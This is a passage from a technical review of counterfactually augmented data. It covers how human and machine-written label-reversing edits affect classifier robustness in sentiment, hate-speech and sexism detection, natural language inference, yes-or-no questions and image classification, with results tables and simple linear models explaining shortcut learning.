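A Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads a text in both directions. The ELMo classifier adds word representations from an earlier language model to a similar network. Classifiers trained on the combined data did better in fourteen of fifteen comparisons, and the exception was ELMo on Amazon, where the difference was less than a point. This is good evidence that they lose less accuracy when film-specific shortcuts stop working, at least for sentiment. The same paper applied the method to pairs of sentences, but later studies failed to reproduce those gains.

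### Signal outside the edits, and traces of the editing

Kaushik and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, they took the original training reviews, deleted the words that the editors had changed, trained classifiers on the remaining text, and tested them on complete reviews. The remaining text fits either label, since the editors kept it when they reversed the review. The SVM still reached 57.8% accuracy, Naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The unedited text therefore helps predict the label, although some of that signal may be weak evidence that a different editor would have changed.

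BERT scored 49.2% in this test. BERT may be less likely to learn weak shortcuts, but the test can't establish this, because the classifiers were trained on reviews with parts removed and tested on complete ones. That difference alone may explain BERT's low score.

The second check tested whether a classifier can tell revised reviews from originals, which would let it keep using shortcuts. BERT did so with 77.3% accuracy and Naive Bayes with 69.2%, so the editing leaves a trace that a classifier could exploit. However, if the classifiers had relied mainly on this trace, they would have been unlikely to improve on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which no one had edited.

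### A simple model of why the edits help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to explain when a classifier would use a shortcut at all. Let x₁ stand for the evidence, x₂ for another feature such as genre, y for the label (here a number), and z for a hidden factor that influences both features:

x₁ = bz + u₁

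x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

The u's are independent Gaussian noise. Genre has no effect on the label, but the two correlate because of z. With perfect measurements and enough data, a linear regression that predicts y from x₁ and x₂ gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero, so the model doesn't learn a shortcut.

Now suppose that the regression sees x₁ only with a random measurement error of variance s. If a, b and c are 1, and z and the u's all have variance 1, the weights become

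weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)

weight on x₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

At s = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and at s = 3 they are equal. Genre is now useful because it gives some information about z, and so about the part of the evidence that the measurement missed. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network trained on limited data represents the evidence imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement error, though they don't think the words of a review are literally measured with error.

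An editor who reverses a review sets x₁ without regard to z. In the edited data, x₂ no longer correlates with x₁ or y, so its weight is zero however badly x₁ is measured. The researchers also analysed a version in which the reviewer's opinion comes first and determines the words. In that version, x₂ receives some weight even without measurement error, and editing also removes its link to the label. They call the analysis speculative, since real text doesn't divide neatly into an x₁ and an x₂.

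### Adding noise to marked and unmarked words

The model suggests testing whether marked words really are the evidence by adding noise to them and, separately, to the rest of the text. If they are the evidence, noise in them should make a classifier rely more on shortcuts and do worse on other kinds of text. Noise in the rest of the text should make it rely more on the marked words, so its accuracy on other kinds of text should stay about the same or improve.

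Kaushik and colleagues replaced growing shares of the marked or unmarked words in the 1,707 original training reviews with random words, then retrained the classifiers. They compared the words that editors had changed with words selected by two automatic methods, attention weights and gradient-based saliency scores. The table gives accuracy on Yelp after they replaced all the marked or all the unmarked words. With no words replaced, accuracy was 79.9% for the SVM and 83.7% for BERT.

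| Source of the marks | SVM, noise in marked words | SVM, noise in unmarked words | BERT, noise in marked words | BERT, noise in unmarked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 51.5 | 81.4 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Attention | 75.9 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Saliency | 72.2 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 53.1 |

With human edits, the SVM behaved as the model predicts. Noise in the edited words reduced its accuracy on Yelp almost to chance, while noise in all the other words raised it slightly, even though accuracy on movie reviews fell from 87.8% to 78.0%. BERT fits the prediction less well, because noise in all the unedited words also lowered its accuracy on Yelp by almost 14 points. Replacing only 10% to 30% of those words did raise it slightly, to about 85%. Replacing all of them leaves only scattered fragments of normal text, which may be too little for a model that depends on context.

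The results were different when a saliency method chose which words to mark. Replacing the marked words, those with high saliency scores, with noise lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp by only one point, while replacing the unmarked words lowered it nearly to chance. Most of the useful evidence must therefore have been in the unmarked words. The noise test measures only whether the marked words support predictions on other datasets, so this result doesn't show that the saliency scores were unfaithful.

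Highlighting may find much of the same evidence as rewriting. Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test with the phrases that Zaidan's annotators had marked, using Longformer, a model similar to BERT for longer texts. Its accuracy on Yelp fell from 88.6% to 62.2% with noise in the marked phrases, but only to 84.7% with noise everywhere else. The SVM's accuracy was almost the same in both cases (59.3% and 61.6%). The researchers argue for rewriting partly because any neural network can train on revised reviews, while it is less clear how to train one on highlights.

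### Sexism and hate speech

Editors mostly change expressions of opinion in movie reviews, but in sexist or hateful posts the easiest edit is often to change the target. In one example from *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021), an editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". About 79% of the edits for sexism changed a gendered word.

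They trained BERT either on original posts alone or on a mix of original and edited posts, with the same total number of examples in each case. The scores are F-scores averaged over the labels.

| Task | Same source, originals | Same source, mixture | Other source, originals | Other source, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
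| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In all three tasks, classifiers trained on the mixture of original and rewritten examples did worse than those trained on originals alone on text from the same source, but better on text from elsewhere, with the largest gain for sexism. When the researchers inspected the weights of linear classifiers, they found that those trained on originals relied on words such as "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism, whereas those trained on the mixture gave more weight to emotional words, gendered words and slurs.

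Giving gendered words more weight has drawbacks as well as benefits, because mentioning women isn't sexist. The data for sexism contain edits in only one direction, from sexist to harmless. After the edit above, "should not commentate on sport" occurs with both labels, but "Females" occurs only in the sexist version. The classifier therefore learns from this pair to treat the word for the group as the evidence, when the evidence is the combination of the group and the claim about it.

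*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested this on posts that mention gender or identity. When BERT was trained on the edited data, its false positive rate for sexism, the share of harmless posts that it flagged, rose from 16% to 37%. The share of sexist posts that it missed fell from 64% to 33%, so it had become more likely to flag any post. Such a classifier could silence people who describe their own experience of abuse, because they use the same words as their abusers.

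Results for hate speech were less consistent. False positives rose from 36% to 43% on ordinary posts that mention identities, but fell from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, partly because BERT now correctly classified sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest the variety of edits explains the difference, since more than half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words. They recommend mixing edits to identity words with other kinds, such as added negations.

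### Programs as editors

Human rewriting is slow, so researchers soon tried to automate it. In their 2020 study, Kaushik and colleagues tested four programs that change the sentiment of a sentence. On Amazon reviews, all four classifiers in the comparison did worse with any program's output added to their training data than with more original reviews added. The programs did better in some of the other tests, but human revisions always outperformed them.

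Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, used a simpler method, replacing words with their antonyms. They trained a linear classifier and listed the words with large weights. For each word, they searched for a pair of sentences with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from one such word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the best pair was similar enough, they treated the word as evidence. They selected 32 words this way for the movie reviews, and people agreed with 27 of the choices. A program then replaced the selected words with antonyms throughout the training data and reversed the labels.

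| Source of the reversed copies | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on human revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonyms of words chosen by the program | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonyms of 282 words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Human rewriting | 81.8 | 86.9 |

Choosing a list of words is much less work than rewriting 1,707 reviews, and it gave almost the same accuracy on revised reviews. But substituting antonyms reduced accuracy on the original reviews by four to seven points. Wang and Culotta attribute this drop to the loss of shortcuts that still work on the originals. That can't be the whole explanation, because human rewriting caused no such drop. Faulty edits probably account for much of the drop.

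*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a faulty edit. A reviewer wrote that "unfortunately" they had to rent a console to play a game, but couldn't wait to buy it. The antonym program changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately" and labelled the text negative, although the review is still positive.

A failed edit like this weakens the evidence as well as the shortcut. Suppose half of the copies keep their old sentiment but receive the reversed label. Genre then doesn't predict the label, just as with perfect edits. Reviews containing praise are now labeled positive 75% of the time instead of 100%, so praise still predicts the label, but less reliably. This may be why imperfect edits can help on new kinds of text while hurting on the original kind.

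Howard and colleagues rewrote whole sentences using two versions of GPT-2, one fine-tuned on positive sentences and one on negative sentences. They forced the output to include the main topics of the original, such as "film" and "source material". But in a sample they checked from one variant, only about half of the rewrites had changed the sentiment. They trained RoBERTa on single sentences from the reviews.

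| Source of the reversed copies | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Antonyms | 77.1 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 rewrites (same variant) | 78.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| Human rewriting | 81.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |

The gains are small, and human rewriting slightly reduced accuracy on Yelp. RoBERTa was already above 90% on two of the three collections without copies, so it had less room to improve than the 2019 classifiers. Rewrites without the required topics were less useful on almost every test, which suggests that the copies need to stay close to the originals, not just add text with the opposite sentiment.

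Another approach is to let the program edit freely and work out the label afterwards. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, generated 1,000 edited sentences, some of which changed the label. People labelled 100 of them. A second classifier, trained on those 100, then predicted the label of each of the other 900 from the original sentence, its label, the edited sentence, and the first classifier's predictions for both sentences.

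Training on the resulting examples reduced RoBERTa's error rate from 15.7% to 10.4% on Yelp reviews and from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon clothing reviews. When the researchers had the original classifier label the edits alone, the error rates were 15.8% and 20.5%, so the same kind of edits gave no benefit without better labels.

Larger language models write better edits. In *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's edits were nearly as good as human edits for sexism and hate speech, while two smaller models often failed to change the label. ChatGPT rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the speaker had no preference for female or male ones. For sexism, training on a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best results on data from other sources, but Sen and colleagues still recommend that people check the labels.

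More recently, *SALAD* (2025) uses a narrower prompt, which directs a language model to the types of word that most affect a classifier's accuracy, such as adjectives, and tells it to reverse the label with a minimal change. Contrastive training then separates each original from its reversed copy. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends machine-written counterfactuals to several languages, and reports that training on them generally made classifiers more robust on SIB200, a multilingual collection of texts labelled by topic.

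Language models can also write reversed examples for testing. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), each model rewrites political posts to reverse their sentiment, selects a version and then classifies it. A wrong answer can therefore come from a bad rewrite or a bad classification, and the researchers don't present the rewritten posts as an independently validated benchmark.

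## Reversed labels in sentence-pair reasoning, where the gains disappeared

Kaushik and colleagues also had people edit pairs of sentences, and at first the results looked as good as they had for movie reviews. Later studies compared training on the edited pairs with training on an equal number of ordinary ones and found little or no benefit on new kinds of text.

### The hypothesis-only shortcut

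In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It predicts whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or could be true or false (neutral). If the premise is "Students are inside of a lecture hall", then "Students are indoors" is an entailment and "Students are on the soccer field" is a contradiction.

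The evidence for the label is a relation between the two sentences, so a classifier shouldn't be able to find the label from the hypothesis alone. It often can in SNLI, a standard collection of 570,000 pairs. Workers read a description of a scene, the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They developed habits, such as writing "no" or "never" in contradictions. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on 500,000 of these hypotheses without their premises, and it classified 69.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

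To weaken this shortcut, the researchers collected four edited versions of each of about 1,670 training pairs. Two versions change only the hypothesis, once for each of the other labels, and two change only the premise. For example, "He is fishing" is neutral if the premise describes a man standing on a riverbank, and an editor made it a contradiction by adding that he was there "with only a camera". Other workers checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The originals and edits together came to 8,300 pairs.

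Three of the five versions of a pair share the same hypothesis but have different labels, so a rule that ignores the premise gets exactly one of the three right. The Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses of these 8,300 pairs was 44.0% accurate on ordinary test pairs, down from 69.0% with a training set sixty times larger. Part of that drop came from the smaller training set. With 8,300 ordinary hypotheses, accuracy was 60.2%, so the edits account for about 16 points of the drop.

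That test measures only how much the hypothesis reveals in the training data. To see what a classifier learns from both sentences, Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on complete pairs.

| Training pairs | Ordinary test pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 augmented | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

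The 20-point gain on edited premises is consistent with BERT relying less on the hypothesis alone, and even training on 500,000 ordinary pairs didn't match it. But the training and test edits came from the same project and followed the same instructions. The researchers had also tested the movie-review classifiers on tweets and on reviews of products and local businesses, but they ran no such test for sentence pairs.

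### Augmented pairs against the same number of ordinary pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing test by training RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs that the editors had started from (the seeds). They drew five samples of ordinary pairs and trained 20 times on each set. The main test was MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text.

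RoBERTa did better on MNLI with the augmented pairs than with the seeds alone, but no better than with the ordinary pairs, so new, unedited pairs were just as useful as the edited ones. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later made the same comparison and got almost the same accuracy, 70.8% with ordinary pairs and 70.6% with augmented ones, averaged over the two halves of MNLI's validation set.

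Huang and colleagues also used sets of challenge examples, each aimed at a known weakness. Most showed no clear difference between training on ordinary pairs and training on augmented ones, but the negation test did. It adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but introduces a word that is common in contradictions. RoBERTa did worse on this test when trained on augmented pairs than when trained on ordinary pairs or the seeds alone. Since the augmented set contains the seeds, the edits must have caused the drop. Qiu and colleagues' later comparison found 52.5% accuracy on the negation test with ordinary pairs and 45.8% with augmented ones.

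Edited pairs probably didn't help on MNLI partly because they repeat most of the wording of their originals. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct words and word sequences in each training set.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 augmented pairs | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
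| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The augmented set has about 70% as many distinct sequences of two to four words as the ordinary set. Editors were told to change as little as possible, so the shortcut appears with both the original and the new label, but each new pair also adds less new language. These two effects may roughly cancel out on MNLI.

### What an edit has to cost

If edits cost less than new examples, the two should be compared at equal cost rather than in equal numbers. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) did this in *More Bang for Your Buck*, using BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. Workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the results. This expanded 4,000 questions into a set of 17,000.

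Let *r* be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. If a new question costs 1, a group of *c* questions, made up of one new question and its edits, costs

1 + (c − 1) r

With a budget of 1,500 and *r* = 1/3, researchers can buy either 1,500 new questions or 750 new questions with three edits each, for 3,000 examples in all.

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sets of equal cost and tested it on 339 questions that experts had edited and 260 questions from MultiRC, another collection. When an edited question cost 0.6 times as much as a new one (*r* = 0.6), training on the sets with edits improved results by about 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC. When the two cost the same (*r* = 1), the results were about the same as with new questions. So an edited question helped about as much as a new one, and the advantage came from getting more questions for the same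 money.

They paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one would cost $0.60, though they didn't know what BoolQ's makers had paid. Editing sentence pairs may not save money. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit a pair as to write a new one, and conclude that paying for edits then has no obvious value. Edits can still be useful when new examples are unavailable, as in a language with little text.

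### When editors change only part of the evidence

Equal value per example is still disappointing for a method that should remove shortcuts. Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise describes a lady with her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

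If editors always change the verb, the word "two" occurs equally often with both labels. Reversed copies similarly make mentions of romance useless for predicting a review's label. But the number of children is evidence, and nothing in these pairs trains a classifier to use it.

Joshi and He show this with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The evidence x_r and the shortcut x_s are lists of numbers that depend on the label (they call them robust and spurious features):

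x_r = y μ_r + noise

x_s = y μ_s + noise

Here μ_r and μ_s are vectors of the average values for positive examples, each with length 1. The noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The evidence and the shortcut differ only in that the link between x_s and the label may not hold in new data.

Ordinary training with linear regression on unlimited data gives the evidence weights of μ_r/3 and the shortcut weights of μ_s/3. It treats the two equally because they look the same in the training data. The ideal model gives the evidence weights of μ_r/2 and the shortcut weights of 0.

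In a complete edit, an editor moves all the evidence by −2yμ_r, so that it looks like typical evidence for the opposite label, and leaves the shortcut unchanged. In the combined data, the shortcut no longer correlates with the label, and regression gives the ideal weights.

**Incomplete edits.** Suppose the evidence has two parts, x₁, which editors change, and x₂, which they never touch. The edited part's share of the signal, m, is the sum of the squares of its averages. In the combined data, neither x₂ nor the shortcut correlates with the label. Regression gives both a weight of 0 and gives x₁ the weights μ₁/(1 + m).

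Joshi and He measure excess error, the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data in which the shortcut is pure noise. For ordinary training it is 1/6. For incomplete edits, multiplying out the square gives

excess error = 1/2 + m/(1 + m) − 2m/(1 + m) = (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

The table gives each weight as a multiple of the feature's average value. The last column is the share of test examples whose output has the correct sign.

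| Training data | Edited evidence | Unedited evidence | Shortcut | Excess error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 76% |
| Edits cover a quarter of the signal | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 69% |
| Edits cover half | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 76% |
| Edits cover three quarters | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 81% |
| Edits cover everything | 0.50 | n/a | 0 | 0 | 84% |

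In this model, edits help only if they cover more than half of the signal. With less coverage, losing the unedited evidence hurts more than removing the shortcut helps. Joshi and He report a higher threshold, about 0.767, because their derivation mistakenly treats x₁ and x₂ as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. It therefore has m where the formula above has 2m/(1 + m). Correcting this lowers the threshold to 0.5, which is also the threshold when performance is measured by accuracy, but their argument still holds.

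The threshold also depends on how the shortcut changes in the test data. If it reverses instead of turning into noise, the model trained on originals falls to 50% accuracy, and a model trained on edits that cover any of the evidence does better. Incomplete edits therefore reduce accuracy most when the shortcut was fairly harmless.

The linear model may also explain why the same method worked better on reviews. Most of the evidence in a review is in its expressions of opinion, which editors change. In a sentence pair, the evidence can be a verb, a number, a place or a piece of clothing.

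### Training on one type of edit

Joshi and He then looked for the same effect in real data. They sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit, such as inserting words, replacing single words ("swimming" with "running"), replacing short phrases, changing a quantity, or adding or removing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

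| Training data | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on insertions or word replacements did best on their own type of edit and usually did worse than the comparison model on the others. The largest drop, from 69.3% to 55.0%, was for a model trained on insertions and tested on negations, but that test set has only 80 examples, so the drop amounts to about 11 of them. The drops on larger test sets, such as the 406 examples with word replacements, are smaller. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because they cover so many kinds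 of change.

The effect also depends on the proportion of edits. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 pairs of which only a tenth were edits, the harm mostly disappeared. Models trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negations, the same as models trained on ordinary pairs. All three types of edit raised overall accuracy by one and a half to two points. The many ordinary pairs presumably kept the other kinds of evidence useful.

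On BoolQ, where 683 of 9,427 training questions were edits, the results were better still. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all four other types of edit, by 2 to 12 points. Training on negations lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by less than three points. Incomplete edits can therefore push a classifier away from useful evidence, but they seldom do so when most of a large training set is unedited.

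Further tests on MNLI fit this account. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs but included more types of edit, accuracy rose. When they trained on growing portions of Kaushik and colleagues' augmented data, it worked better than an equal number of ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, ordinary pairs worked better, which suggests that the further edits mostly repeated the same few types. In the BoolQ experiments, adding more edited data lowered scores on MultiRC.

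The advantage was also smaller for a better pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with augmented data and 59.7% with ordinary data, but RoBERTa did worse with augmented data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, could already learn to use varied evidence from the few ordinary pairs that contain it.

### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

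Reversed copies cancel a shortcut only if editors don't change the words it relies on. But the quickest way to write a contradiction is often to add "not", and removing a negation can turn a contradiction into an entailment. In one example from Kaushik and colleagues, an editor did the latter by changing "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses". Both kinds of edit strengthen the link between negation and contradiction.

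Joshi and He found this in the data as a whole. Most seed hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the share was higher in the augmented set. They tested models on the negation test from Huang's study and on a set of MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Models trained on ordinary pairs scored 57.5% on the first and 63.3% on the second, while models trained on augmented pairs scored 49.6% and 55.7%. The stronger link between negation and contradiction probably caused the drop that Huang and colleagues saw.

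Another shortcut in SNLI is word overlap. If nearly all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment. Augmented data strengthened that association too, but the effect on classifiers is less clear. On HANS, a test in which such pairs are often not entailments, models trained on either augmented or ordinary data got less than 10% of the non-entailments right, so the test couldn't show a difference. On an easier word-overlap test, Qiu and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 64.8% with augmented pairs and 61.8% with ordinary ones.

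### More varied edits from a program

If the trouble is that people make the same few edits, a program that varies them more might help. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, present such a program, which needs no human edits to learn from. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier trained on the original data gives each word a saliency score, based on how strongly a small change to the word's internal representation would affect the output. The highest-scoring words become the rationale.
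2. A language model, T5, learns to fill in the missing rationale when given the rest of the text and a label.
3. The program removes the rationale from a training example, and T5 fills the gap for a different label.
4. The classifier labels the result, and the program keeps it only if that label matches the intended one.

In the second step, T5 could ignore the label and simply restore the original words. The training loss therefore has two parts. If z is the rationale, made up of words zₜ, and y is the correct label, then

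loss = −Σₜ log P(zₜ | rest, y) − α Σ_ŷ Σₜ log(1 − P(zₜ | rest, ŷ))

where ŷ runs over the other labels, α sets the weight of the second part, and each probability also depends on the words of z already filled in. The first part rewards T5 for producing the original words with the original label, and the second penalises it for producing them with any other label. Adding the second part raised the share of edits that reversed the label from 42% to 69%, and the edits also became more varied.

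Wen and colleagues started from 20,000 SNLI pairs and added one round of edits. The table gives average accuracy on six tests, including MNLI.

| Training data | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 originals | 60.4 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| With synonyms swapped in | 61.0 | 70.3 | 76.0 |
| With human edits | 65.4 | 73.3 | 78.1 |
| With AutoCAD edits | 68.4 | 73.6 | 78.3 |

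AutoCAD did at least as well as human edits, though the human edits covered only some of the originals. Ten rounds of edits instead of one raised the BERT average further, to 70.9%. The comparison with synonyms shows that the kind of alteration matters. But the results don't refute Huang and colleagues, because no training set added the same number of new ordinary pairs instead. That is the comparison in which human edits had lost their advantage.

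The program also depends on a classifier trained on the same data the program is meant to correct. If that classifier relies on a shortcut, it may mark the shortcut as the rationale, and in the last step it may reject good edits in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. To limit this, Wen and colleagues edited only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly. Even so, the agreement between the classifier's rationales and people's was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

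### Comparing each pair with the rest of the batch

PairCFR keeps the human edits but changes the training method. Qiu and colleagues observe that an original and its reversed copy differ only in the edited words. Raising the weight of those words separates the two scores, while raising the weight of a shared word moves both in the same direction. Ordinary cross-entropy training therefore tends to neglect the shared words, even when they are evidence.

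PairCFR puts each original in the same training batch as its reversed copies and adds a contrastive loss. For an example i and another example p with the same label, this is

contrastive loss = −log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / ( exp(s_ip/τ) + Σₙ exp(s_in/τ) ) ]

averaged over every such p. Here s is the cosine similarity between the classifier's internal vectors for two examples, n runs over all the examples in the batch with a different label, and τ controls how strongly training separates them. The examples n include the reversed copy, but also unrelated sentences, which differ from the original in many more words. To tell the original apart from all of them, the classifier has to use more than the edited words. The total loss is a weighted sum of this loss and cross-entropy.

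Qiu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on equally large sets. The average covers MNLI's two halves and tests of negation, word overlap and spelling errors.

| Training | MNLI | Negation | Word overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 70.8 | 52.5 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary pairs, contrastive | 71.5 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| Augmented pairs | 70.6 | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Augmented pairs, PairCFR | 72.0 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 66.8 |

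PairCFR more than made up for the loss on negation and beat ordinary training by about two points on average. Some of that gain comes from contrastive training itself, because a version that used copies translated into another language and back, instead of reversed pairs, was only 0.9 points behind. With BERT, however, that version scored no better than ordinary training, and PairCFR scored three points higher than both, though it was still slightly worse than ordinary training on negation (39.2% against 41.0%).

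Putting originals and copies in the same batch, without the contrastive loss, raised RoBERTa's average from 63.8% to 66.0% but lowered T5's by a point. For BERT, the contrastive loss worked better when it left out neutral pairs, perhaps because neutral hypotheses have so little in common. *SALAD* avoids this problem by generating only reversed copies that switch between entailment and contradiction.

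Qiu and colleagues also report that T5 did better with 8,300 augmented pairs and PairCFR (64.5%) than with 20,000 ordinary pairs (61.2%). Nearly all of that difference comes from the word-overlap test, where accuracy rose from 52.9% to 67.1%. The average gain on MNLI was less than a point, and accuracy on negation did not improve.

### Edits written by larger language models

The two studies from 2026 with results on sentence pairs used edits written by a large language model, which produced either smaller gains than human edits or no gains at all. *iFlip* compares human and model edits on SNLI. Adding human edits of the hypothesis raised a classifier's accuracy from 40.9% to 58.4%, while adding edits by OLMo2-7B resulted in 37.5% to 44.1%, depending on the feedback OLMo2 received while revising them. The starting accuracy is barely above chance, so the differences may not be as large for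 a better classifier.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* tests language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as editors on a multilingual version of MNLI. Training a multilingual BERT classifier on English pairs and their edits raised its accuracy by one to three points on English but lowered it by two to five points on Arabic. Only 43% to 51% of the English edits changed the prediction of the classifier they targeted, compared with about 90% of edits in topic classification. A common fault was adding a negation that didn't produce the intended label, so language models make some of the same easy edits as people, but less successfully.

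*Macro* (2026) tests a much larger classifier, Gemma3-12B, and adds only edits to which a model assigns the intended label. As in the other two studies, the baseline is the original data alone. This comparison can show whether adding the edits to a fixed set of pairs helps, but not whether adding the same number of new pairs would have helped as much.

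## Removing the object from a photograph

Photographs are easier to edit than text in one respect. If someone has drawn a box around a cow, a program can erase the cow without having any grammar to preserve. But it has to fill the gap with something, and a classifier may learn to recognise the fill.

### Training on "not this class"

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, trained classifiers on photographs together with copies from which a program had removed the object. Let x be the photograph and r a mask that is 1 for pixels inside the box and 0 elsewhere. The edited copy is

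x_removed = (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ x̂

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x̂ is the filling. They tried five fillings: plain grey, random noise, the box's own pixels in shuffled order, repeated tiles of the surrounding background, and content from a generative network trained to complete images.

With many classes, removing the cow from a photograph can leave an empty field that belongs to none of them, so the usual loss doesn't apply. Chang and colleagues considered three replacement losses. Here p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c on the edited copy, y is the original class and K is the number of classes.

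| Target | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anything but y | −log(1 − p_y) | Best |
| Equal probability for all K classes | −(1/K) Σ log p_c − log K | Poor at removing the shortcut |
| Equal probability for all classes except y | −(1/(K − 1)) Σ log p_c − log(K − 1), summing over c ≠ y | Worse than "anything but y" |

The "anything but y" loss is 2.30 if the classifier still gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 after the cow is removed from the photograph, and 0.11 if it gives 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. With only two classes, using this loss is the same as training on the opposite label.

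A companion loss uses copies that keep the object and change the background:

x_background = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x̂

These copies keep their label. The full training loss for one photograph is

loss = −log p(y | x) − log(1 − p(y | x_removed)) − log p(y | x_background)

### Objects on the wrong background

The main test comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish to make ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One test set takes the new background from another photograph of the same class, while a second always takes it from the next class on the list, so all the dogs might appear against backgrounds from bird photographs.

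The table gives the accuracy that Chang and colleagues report, averaged over three training runs. The saliency penalty, described below, discourages sensitivity to background pixels.

| Training | Original photographs | Background from same class | Background from next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 71.0 | 47.5 |
| Weak saliency penalty | 82.5 | 71.4 | 48.5 |
| Objects removed, tiles | 81.9 | 58.8 | 45.9 |
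| Objects removed, grey | 82.4 | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| Objects removed, generated filling | 80.5 | 68.7 | 50.0 |
| Backgrounds shuffled | 83.5 | 73.8 | 53.3 |
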